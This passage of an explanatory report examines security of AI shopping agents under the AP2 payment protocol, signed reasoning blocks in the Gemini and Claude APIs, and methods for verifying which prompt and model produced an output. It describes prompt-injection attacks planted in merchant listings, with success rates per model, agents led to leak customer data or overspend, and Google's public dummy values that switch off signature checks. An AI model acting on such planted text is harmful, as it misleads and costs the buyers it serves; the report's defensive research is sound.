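The constraint is still useful, since it would have stopped the agent from spending $500. But anyone who can influence the agent could make it overspend by up to $40, the gap between the cheapest suitable product and the cap. The manager could prevent this with a cap of $85, but would need to know the prices beforehand. Listing only the $80 headset would also work, but then the manager would be making the choice meant for the agent. Tracking influence on each field, as CXI does, would flag the product choice because merchant text shaped it, but a shopping agent has little other than merchant text to base its choice on.

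Two details of version 0.2 could let an agent spend more than even the $120 limit. The cap applies to one purchase, and AP2 forbids the agent from signing overlapping purchases under the same open mandate. However, the security section assigns that duty, possibly by mistake, to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which AP2 defines as the language model. Wallets and card networks are allowed to reject duplicates but don't have to, and if none did, a hijacked agent could buy two $115 headsets for $230. The documentation also defines the cap in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. If the agent wrote 12000 for $120 and the wallet's developer had followed that example, the wallet would enforce a cap of $12,000.

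A signed record may not help the manager get the $35 back. The dispute guidance published with AP2 version 0.1 covers cases where an agent picks the wrong item. If the buyer approved the cart, the key evidence is the buyer's signature on it. If the buyer was away, the adjudicator compares the purchase with the signed intent, and in the headset example the two match. The guidance isn't binding, since each payment network sets its own liability rules.

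### Tests with merchants' text

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports an early test of an AP2 shopping agent built with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used one request, for outdoor basketball shoes, and ten trials per condition. Without an attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. With instructions planted in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials.

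Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and two in ten with a rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking the agent displayed, which may differ from what ends up in a signed cart.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) traces the attacks through to the signed cart in AP2's version 0.2 sample software. In its tests, the buyer is honest and a merchant plants the attack text in its product listings. The tests use Google's small Flash-Lite models, the samples' default.

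| Attack | What the text changes | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | whose payment methods the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | the cart's contents, price or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | which listed product the agent picks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The three rates don't all come from the same model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the successor to the documented default, on which Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time. The rates for Vault and Branded Whisper come from the last of three rounds of rewording, and in the first round they were 32% and 14%. A real merchant could also reword its listings, so the final rates are a reasonable measure of the danger from a persistent attacker but would overstate the danger from a careless one.

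Vault and Branded Whisper plant instructions, while Selection Whisper plants only a false statement of fact, for example about a product's availability, which the agent then uses in its ordinary reasoning. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may therefore not help much against Selection Whisper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on a false factual claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

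Louck and colleagues ran Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were no more resistant, with rates of 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was initially zero because a length limit cut off its replies before they named a product. For comparison, the attack succeeded 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

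Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested another option. Asking the merchant offers little protection if the merchant is dishonest, but the model at least treated the stock claim as something to check. A model could also score well on this test by distrusting every stock notice, including true ones.

The paper argues that buyers can't simply pay for a resistant model, and supports this with Vault Whisper results from eight models. One of its examples, a pair of models with the same price, is weak because both failed badly, leaking data in 95% and 85% of 20 trials each. Google's models are a better example, since the open model Gemma 4 leaked in 5% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaked in 95%.

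AP2 is not the cause of the Selection results, since the same attack changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent framework and 29 of 30 on another, and the choice never changed in the 30 control trials on each. Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable. The attack failed all eight times when Louck and colleagues pasted the false statement into the chat. But when the assistant fetched a web page containing such a statement, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never did so when the page had no such statement. The counts are small, but they suggest that the assistant's defences work better on text a user types than on content it retrieves.

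### Who sets the constraints

AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. Louck and colleagues found that the one for buyers who are present builds its mandates without constraints, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty. They present this as a hole in the containment AP2 relies on. The criticism is only partly fair, because in version 0.2 constraints are meant for open mandates, and a buyer who is present approves the finished cart instead. But that approval is a weak check on the agent's choice, since a cart with the $115 headset doesn't show the $80 one the agent passed over.

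The sample agent for purchases made while the buyer is absent does set two constraints, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied both checks to the recorded results of successful attacks on 27 models.

| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | payee list blocked all |
| Price raised above the displayed one | 534 | cap at the displayed price blocked all |
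| Unrequested item added at the same total | 597 | cap blocked none |
| Dearer product chosen | 567 | a tight cap blocked all, a generous budget does not |

These results come from replaying recorded outcomes, and nobody has yet tested that agent live against Selection Whisper. They still support AP2's claim that constraints contain some of the most damaging attacks, provided the constraints are set correctly.

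Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the constraints, and an attacker can steer it at that point too. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic analysis of version 0.2 from August, demonstrates this with a buyer who wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need some headroom, and its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies the range into an open mandate and leaves out the payee restriction. The buyer sees the $80 ceiling described as headroom and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. All the signatures are valid, and the price is within the signed limit.

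The attack works only if a second model that should have caught the difference has a loosened prompt and the buyer trusts an explanation on the screen. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and refuse a maximum above the buyer's limit. The last check would require the surface to get the limit directly from the buyer, because the agent could pass on the wrong number.

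The analysis lists 48 threats and rates eight of them as high. Most of the work behind the list is careful, but the ratings depend heavily on the formula, which averages a conventional severity score with a score for agent-like traits such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiplies the result by 0.97. Text that poisons the agent's context before signing scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. Replaying a mandate against a single agent has a higher conventional score, 8.9, but a trait score of only 4.0, so its final score is 6.3, a medium rating. Eight other raters reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement shows that people can apply the formula consistently, but it doesn't show that an attack is less serious because it needs less autonomy.

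Five demonstrations cover the eight high-rated threats. Besides the camera purchase, they include:

- an agent that accepts a look-alike protocol address and falls back to version 0.1, losing later protections against replay;
- a fraudster's agent that fills in an unsigned risk field to claim an extra identity check that never took place;
- a wallet service that stores approvals for many shops without recording which shop each belongs to, and so gives one shop another's payment token.

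AP2 requires software to match a mandate's version number exactly, but the look-alike address takes effect before any mandate exists. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built their own. Their demonstrations therefore show what a careless implementation would permit, but not how common such implementations are.

The catalogue also includes signatures that may become easier to forge over time. AP2's examples use the elliptic curve P-256, whose security is now in doubt, and companies may keep mandates for years as evidence in disputes. If forging P-256 signatures becomes practical, an adjudicator will need another way to tell an old mandate from a recent forgery.

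### A-VIP and the choice it cannot check

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds checks in ordinary code around the mandates without changing the model. It blocks the Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper attacks.

The Vault Whisper attack works because the sample wallet lets the agent name the account it wants to look up. The lookup happens before the buyer has signed a mandate, so the mandate's constraints can't cover it. Under A-VIP, the agent sends only its session number. The wallet works out which user logged in and issues a single-use token tied to the cart and the merchant. Planted text can't make the agent request another customer's account, because the request has no field for naming an account.

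Louck and colleagues concede that a simple access check at the wallet would also stop the leak. The token also prevents reuse with another cart or merchant. They verified its rules with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small system. Their system had three users and three merchants. Google accepted their report on Vault Whisper as a bug of moderate severity, but the attack still worked on the current sample software when they wrote the paper.

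To defend against Branded Whisper, the shopping agent's software records each product and price as the store displays it. A-VIP compares that record with the signed cart and rejects the cart if it contains an item the store did not display, a changed price, a total that doesn't add up or a payee other than the merchant that listed the product. In tests, these checks blocked all seven kinds of altered cart. Louck and colleagues report no false positives, but they measured this on 68 carts, all from Selection attacks, and argue the rest from arithmetic. In a real shop, the result would depend on merchants listing taxes, delivery and discounts as separate lines, which the design requires.

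A-VIP accepted those 68 carts because each contained a displayed product at its displayed price. The only remaining sign of an attack was that a cheaper product would have met the buyer's request. If the buyer has set no budget, A-VIP therefore asks for confirmation whenever the agent's choice costs more than the cheapest suitable product. This check flagged all 68 steered purchases. A merchant could avoid it by promoting a product at the lowest price or by bundling an unwanted accessory into a single listing, and it doesn't protect a buyer who approves every purchase without reading the confirmation request.

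The checks take about 20 milliseconds of computing time per purchase and don't call a language model. Most of that time goes to a text scanner, which Louck and colleagues treat as a secondary layer. Reworded attacks got past the scanner in 79% of Branded cases and 17% of Vault cases. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 50 deliberately difficult harmless texts. Wallets and payment processors would have to change their software to support the tokens.

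The larger drawback is that A-VIP asks buyers for unnecessary confirmations. In 24 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the 8 with one. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes these questions "without reducing coverage".

The headset example contradicts this. The manager stated a $120 budget, so A-VIP's rule as defined would let the $115 headset through without a question. One passage in the paper does send more expensive products under a generous budget to the confirmation step, but that conflicts with the rule and with the eight tests that state a budget. An implementer could resolve the conflict by asking the buyer about every large price difference, whatever the budget. AP2 already has an error code that a merchant or wallet can use to call an absent buyer back.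 The question would need to show both headsets with their prices, and the manager would have to leave the meeting to answer it.

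## Signed reasoning blocks in the Gemini and Claude APIs

Several companies have to be able to trust an AP2 mandate. Google and Anthropic already run a simpler check, in which the same company creates the check value and later verifies it. The check covers the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or calls a tool. Developers encounter it when they use recent Gemini and Claude models through an API, the interface that other software uses to call a model.

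### Why the customer stores the reasoning

These APIs are usually stateless, meaning that the provider doesn't rely on a record of the conversation between requests. The customer's application sends back the whole history at each step. It can easily do this for messages the customer can see, but providers keep most of a model's reasoning private. Without that reasoning, the model would have to continue a half-finished task with no record of why it made its last tool call.

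Providers could store the reasoning themselves, but some customers don't allow them to retain data, and others manage their own histories. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning, gives the result to the customer and decrypts it when the customer sends it back. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares this to a "save state".

The provider also needs to know that nobody has changed the reasoning in the meantime. In tests by Ye and colleagues, planted commands were much more likely to succeed when accompanied by text that imitated a model's reasoning. An attacker who could write into the field reserved for reasoning would have at least as good a chance of success. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), providers use authenticated encryption, which combines a cipher with a MAC, but none had published its scheme in detail by July 2026.

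### The flight and the taxi

Google's *Thought signatures* uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The application gives Gemini 3 a tool for each job.

1. The application sends the request. Gemini returns a call to the flight tool, with signature A attached.
2. The application runs the tool, which reports a delay and a noon departure. It sends back the request, the call with signature A, and the result. Gemini returns a call to book a taxi for 10 a.m., with signature B attached.
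3. The application books the taxi and sends everything again, with both signatures in their original places and the booking confirmation at the end. Gemini writes its reply to the user.

If the application omits either signature in step 3, the API rejects the request with a 400 (Bad Request) error. The API finds the latest user message that isn't just a tool result and requires a signature for every step after it. When the user asks a new question, a new turn begins and the API no longer checks for A and B.

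When Gemini makes several function calls at once, only the first carries a signature. In another of Google's examples, the user asks for the weather in Paris and London, and Gemini signs only the Paris call. The last part of a text answer may also carry a signature. Omitting that one causes no error, but later answers may be worse.

Nobody signs the tool results. If the flight service wrongly reports a delay, Gemini books an unnecessary taxi and both signatures are still valid. It is also unclear whether signature B covers the details of the call, so the API might not reject a stored history in which the application changed 10 a.m. to 9 a.m. but kept the signature. The error Google documents is for a missing signature.

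### Google's dummy signatures

Some legitimate histories contain tool calls that Gemini never made. A company may move a half-finished task to Gemini from another vendor's model, whose calls have no Google signatures. Or the company's own code may have run a tool according to a fixed rule, and the company wants to give Gemini the result.

For these cases, Google publishes two dummy values, `skip_thought_signature_validator` and `context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go`. Putting either one in the signature field turns off the check for that call. Google strongly discourages this, and Google Cloud calls it a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

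Because the values are public, any customer can add a call that Gemini never made, such as one showing that Gemini has already booked the taxi. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that Gemini made the calls in the history. But the dummy value contains no reasoning, so it lets the customer omit the reasoning but not forge it. Google's servers can also detect which requests used the exemption.

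This weakness probably does little harm here, though it would be serious in a payment protocol. Google Cloud says the strict check is meant to improve tool use, which mainly requires catching signatures that developers lose by accident. A customer who deliberately falsifies the history mostly misleads an assistant they pay for. The danger is greater in an application that lets outsiders insert structured data into its stored conversations, since they could add false calls too.

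### Claude's encrypted reasoning

Claude's API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks". Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block has a text field and a signature field. The text is at most a summary written by a different model, and on recent models it is empty by default. The signature field holds the full reasoning, encrypted. When the application sends the block back, Anthropic's server decrypts this field to recover the reasoning and uses it to verify that Claude generated the block.

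Customers can't read the reasoning in their own logs. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes a user who looked for the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. Even when there is a summary, customers can't compare it with the original.

During tool use, the application must return every thinking block unchanged. Outside tool use, it may omit reasoning from earlier turns, but it may not omit a block between two that it keeps.

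The check protects against the white line in the quarterly report no better than Rajagopalan and Rao's hash chain does. If Claude reads the line and reasons that it should send the salary file, the API still authenticates that reasoning, because Claude wrote it.

An attacker also does not need access to the thinking block, since the imitation reasoning worked when Ye and colleagues put it in an ordinary web page. The signature keeps forged text out of the reasoning field but does not affect how a model interprets text elsewhere.

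### Replaying a genuine block

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green examined reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The protected data behaved like authenticated ciphertext, and any change to it produced an error. He found no digital signature in Anthropic's blocks, even though the field is named `signature`.

But both providers accepted unmodified blocks that Green replayed in another conversation, even under a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while Claude's were more restricted. Green inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers.

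In most of his tests, the replayed block had no visible effect. In one, however, a model in a new account produced a number that it had reasoned about only in the old account. This is good evidence that the server passed the old reasoning to the model rather than accepting the block and ignoring it.

The replayed blocks were genuine and unaltered, so the encryption had worked in that respect, but nothing tied them to the conversation they came from.

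Green also showed that the length of a block, or the time a model takes to respond, can reveal information about hidden reasoning. If a model does more work when a secret has one value than when it has another, an observer may be able to infer the secret without decrypting anything, so better encryption would not solve this.

Green was modest about his results and could not get a model to reveal especially sensitive data from a replayed block. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers. Green still thought both companies should stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. In August, he added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

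### Tying the reasoning to the conversation

Anthropic introduced a stricter check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, a thinking block from the newer models is valid only if the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote it. If any of them has changed, the API refuses the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks and lets Claude continue.

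Anthropic has not published how the check works, but a MAC could provide it by covering the earlier conversation along with the reasoning:

tag = MAC(K, encrypted reasoning || hash of everything before it)

Here K is a key that only Anthropic holds. If somebody edits an earlier message, the server computes a different hash and the tag no longer matches. This would give the history much the same protection as the hash chain in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, except that only someone with the key could recompute the tag.

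Suppose the user makes the flight-and-taxi request to Claude, and Claude reasons before each tool call. The stricter check detects two kinds of edit that the older one missed:

| Change in the history that the application sends | Older check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| One character of the encrypted reasoning | refused | refused |
| The flight number in the user's request | accepted | refused |
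| The flight result, after Claude has called the taxi tool | accepted | refused |
| The flight result, before Claude first sees it | accepted | accepted |

The last row shows that the stricter check establishes consistency, not truth. The user's message and the flight result must stay the same once Claude has reasoned about them, but Anthropic can't tell whether the user wrote the message or whether the flight was late. Anything added after the latest thinking block isn't protected yet.

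Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own models. Its help-centre article, also called *Preserved thinking*, explains that a user who altered earlier messages could trick Claude into revealing the hidden reasoning in a later block. Competitors could then use that reasoning for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. On four of the newer models, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. This makes stolen transcripts less useful for distillation and helps protect private information in leaked transcripts.

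So far, the check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, but only accounts created since 31 August on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), when an older account uses Fable 5.1 with the default settings, a block that fails the check still reaches the model, and the API reports the mismatch only if the developer has asked for such reports. The same edited history, sent to the same model, could therefore produce an error for a newer account but not for an older one.

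The stricter check also affects how a company cleans up after an attack. If the company finds the white line in a stored conversation and deletes it, every later thinking block becomes invalid, so Anthropic tells developers to remove those blocks too. Claude loses some useful reasoning, but the precaution is sensible because the planted text may have influenced any of it.

### Only the provider can verify a block

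Suppose the salary file does go out, and the manager wants to prove to an auditor that Claude decided to send it. The company's log contains the encrypted reasoning from just before the email. Neither the manager nor the auditor can decrypt or check it, because Anthropic has the only key.

The auditor could send the conversation back to the API and see whether it accepts the block. This relies on Anthropic to do the check, and acceptance would show only that Claude had produced some reasoning, not what the reasoning was. For the four models that tie blocks to accounts, the check wouldn't work from an unrelated account because the API would drop the block.

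The block would also be poor evidence in a dispute with Anthropic. Anyone who can verify a MAC can also create one, so Anthropic could have made the block at any time. An auditor would need records with public-key signatures, which several draft internet standards propose. Google's thought signatures have the same limitation, since customers have no key to verify them either.

Anthropic can therefore confirm only that Claude wrote a piece of reasoning and, with the stricter check, that the conversation before it is unchanged. Google can confirm only that the current turn contains the signatures it requires, unless the customer has used a dummy value.

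### Software between the customer and the provider

These schemes have caused a good deal of trouble, although they should be unusually easy to deploy. The same company creates and verifies the check value, so nobody has to exchange keys, and the customer only has to return some data unchanged.

In August 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation that signatures would be valid across its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. On 23 January 2026, a provider-side failure began causing invalid-signature errors in conversations that moved between these platforms. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic from the three platforms, each of which still worked on its own.

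Anthropic posted that it had identified the problem at 05:09 UTC and declared it resolved for new requests at 07:47. But responses received between midnight and 08:00 could still cause errors if customers later sent them to a different platform. The fix could not change signatures already saved in customers' histories, so a conversation stored that morning might fail days later.

More often, the fault is in the customer's software. Programs routinely tidy up text, and people who write them may not expect a trailing space to matter. DonaldoDes, in *fix(provider): preserve redacted_thinking blocks and fix signature validation*, a proposed fix to an open-source project, lists code that trimmed the end of the reasoning text as one reason Claude's API rejected returned blocks. Other programs discard data they don't recognise:

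- When Gemini streams a text answer, its signature may arrive in a part with no text. Software that throws away empty parts loses it without getting an error.
- Claude sometimes returns a second kind of reasoning block, labelled `redacted_thinking`. Code that saves only blocks labelled `thinking` loses the second kind, which breaks the exchange during tool use.
- Google Cloud warns developers not to merge a signed part of a message with an unsigned one, a natural thing for a storage program to do with two adjacent pieces of text.

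An application with a damaged conversation history will usually keep getting the same error, because it sends that stored history with each request. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that correcting the code won't fix a conversation whose stored history already contains the faulty edit. The developer has to remove the invalid blocks or tell the API to drop them.

Some deliberate and reasonable edits also fail the stricter Claude check. Many agents save space by replacing old messages with a summary and keeping the latest ones word for word. The reasoning in the retained messages then follows a changed history, so it fails the check. The same happens when an application inserts a temporary reminder and later removes it. Anthropic thinks summarising is probably the most common reason developers will have to change their software.

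In September, Anthropic began offering to write the summary itself and return it as a signed block. Under certain conditions, this keeps the customer's software from breaking the validity check on reasoning in the messages after the summary. The signature doesn't show that the summary is accurate.

Switching models causes a failure that produces no error. A company might start a task with Claude Fable 5.1 and then switch to the cheaper Opus 5.5, which cannot use Fable's reasoning. The API drops Fable's reasoning blocks for that request, and Opus continues from the visible messages. Fable 5.1 can use the reasoning again if the conversation returns to it and the application has kept the blocks.

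Software sometimes switches to another model without the customer asking, for example after a Claude model refuses a request. The second model can't use the first one's reasoning. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software for connecting applications to many models, lists this link between a reasoning block and its model among the changes in Fable 5.1 that create work for gateways.

Losing the reasoning can make a model perform worse even when every request succeeds. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding program, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The change had a bug, which Anthropic later identified as one of three causes of complaints about quality. Anthropic's developers presumably understood the format better than most customers do.

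The check can also become unpredictable when requests go through a gateway, which forwards them to one of several providers. OpenRouter, one such gateway, warns that with Fable 5.1, whether an edited history fails depends on which provider serves the request. An application that works with one provider may therefore stop working when the gateway chooses another. OpenRouter passes the error on and doesn't remove the invalid blocks. It advises developers to add to a history but never edit it.

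Email signatures break in a similar way when a mailing list adds a footer to a signed message. Unlike an email sender, an AI provider can avoid the problem by keeping the conversation on its own server. Anthropic began testing this on 2 November with a feature called message threads. Each request after the first contains only the new messages, so the customer's software can't damage the old reasoning. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a user who returns later than that still depends on the customer's copy.

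## Checking which prompt and model produced an output

If the manager signs the request to summarise the quarterly report, an auditor can later confirm what the manager sent. The signature doesn't show what the provider added or removed when turning the signed bytes into tokens, or which model it used. The signed reasoning blocks in the Gemini and Claude APIs don't help the auditor either, since only the provider can verify them. The auditor needs evidence that ties the output to a particular prompt and model.

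### The prompts that xAI published

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the review process, according to the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to tighten its checks, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

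xAI did put the prompts in a public repository. Git, the software behind GitHub, stores the versions as a hash chain, so a later edit would show. But after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this text does not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI had been copying prompts into the repository by hand.

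The omission may have been an oversight. Signing every published file would not have exposed it, because nobody had published the file containing that line. Willison recommends that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would prevent such oversights, but readers would still depend on xAI's own software to publish the prompt Grok was using.

Asking the chatbot is not a reliable check either. Willison relays a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, sometimes began to print its system prompt before something cut it off. He adds that the model may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

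### Running the model again

The auditor can check more directly by giving the same model the same prompt and comparing the outputs. This requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Even with random sampling switched off, the outputs may differ, because machines that add numbers in different orders round them differently.

An auditor can't easily reproduce the order in which the provider's chips add numbers, because it depends on the type of chip, the server's load and how the provider divides the model among several chips. Some models also send each token through only a few of their parts, and other requests on the server can affect which parts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input through the same software 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different outputs.

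Engineers can make the arithmetic repeat exactly if everyone uses the same chip and program, and the auditor could then compare hashes. Providers with different hardware need a comparison that tolerates rounding differences, which an ordinary hash does not.

### TOPLOC's compact fingerprints

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. Their method has four steps:

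1. As the provider generates an answer, its software reads the activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 4,096 of them per token.
2. It keeps the 128 largest and their positions. Rounding does most damage to small values, which often remain after two large numbers nearly cancel, so the largest values come out much the same on different chips.
3. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial. Just as two points determine a line, 128 points determine a polynomial of degree 127, and storing its coefficients takes less space than storing the points. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes. The full activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
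4. The auditor runs the model over the prompt and answer, finds the 128 largest activations again, and compares them with the values the polynomial gives at those positions.

The auditor's run is faster than the original because the whole answer already exists, so the model can process all its tokens at once.

A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The auditor rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree. In the tests, the number of mismatched exponents separated honest runs from altered ones:

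| Difference between the provider's run and the auditor's | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Chips or software for the attention step | at most 28 |
| Added instruction to always praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC therefore caught every changed prompt and accepted every honest run. Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after studying the errors in honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the exact limit hardly matters for these cases. The test covered only three fairly obvious changes to the prompt. Ong and colleagues expect minor edits to be much harder to detect, so a company might well be able to change one word of a long system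 prompt without being caught.

The auditor also has to know what the prompt is supposed to be. If the provider keeps its system prompt secret, the auditor's run will leave it out and the fingerprints probably won't match. The auditor could then tell that something was different, but not what the difference was.

### Text that the model only processed

TOPLOC has a more basic gap, which is that its check can pass on text the model didn't write. An employee of the provider could write "margins are healthy" by hand, run the model over the manager's prompt followed by that sentence, and record the activations. The auditor's fingerprints would match because the model did process that text.

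Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, but the two papers share four authors, so they are not independent support. Ong and colleagues concede one form of this problem, in which a provider saves money by having a cheap model write the answer and the advertised model only process it afterwards. Catching this requires checking how the provider chose each token.

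### DiFR's shared random seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, does this with a shared random seed. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In one common method, the model gives every possible token a score, the software adds noise generated from the seed, and the token with the highest total wins. A setting called temperature multiplies the noise, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. With a temperature of 1, the next word in the summary might come out like this:

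| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| narrowed | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| grew | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

An auditor with the model and the seed expects "narrowed". If the provider returned "fell", the gap between the totals is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "grew", the gap is 3.1, which is much harder to explain. Token-DiFR caps these gaps and averages them over many tokens, so that one outlier doesn't dominate.

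Honest providers' tokens matched the auditor's exactly more than 98% of the time, so an employee has little room to insert a sentence. But a provider that picks the seed can keep trying new ones until the model produces an answer the provider likes. The customer should therefore choose the seed, and Karvonen and colleagues ask providers to offer a setting for this.

They also tested a simpler check that doesn't need the seed and measures only how unlikely the text is, on average, under the model. A provider can defeat it by using a compressed model and adjusting the temperature until that average looks normal. Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

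### What an AUC above 0.999 means

The tests mainly targeted compression. A provider can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but may make its answers worse. Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three open models, some under honest conditions and some with a deliberate fault. In batches of 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999.

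AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen compressed batch gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC was 0.9993, so the honest batch would get the higher score in about 7 of 10,000 pairs.

But an auditor has to judge one batch at a time, and that requires a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more compressed batches and also accuses more honest ones. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, the figure for the same batches fell to 0.9768. That number is on a rescaled version of AUC. Converted back, it means that the auditor catches about 95% of compressed batches, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%. The same conversion gives these detection rates for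 Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cached intermediate values stored in 8 bits | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the bottom row, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different hardware, and the variation among those runs hid the small change in temperature. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

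False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 batches, one of them compressed, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. About ten honest batches will raise an alarm and the compressed one probably will too, so roughly ten of the eleven alarms will be false. If the provider compresses all its traffic, the auditor can confirm an alarm by testing another batch. But if the provider altered only the board's summary, there would be no other altered output to test. These methods are therefore much better at catching a provider that cuts costs on all its traffic than one that tampers with a single important answer.

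A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares short random projections of the activations and detects 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It requires sending less data than TOPLOC but, like TOPLOC, cannot distinguish text the model generated from text it only processed.

Karvonen and colleagues did not plan to test for changed prompts, but they found some in November 2025 when they compared five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a shared seed. Two companies served something close to what they advertised. The other three had higher divergence scores, and two of those were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Token-DiFR can therefore detect a different prompt even when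 no one is looking for one, although a person had to find the cause. A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by serving the full model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

### A proof that hides the weights

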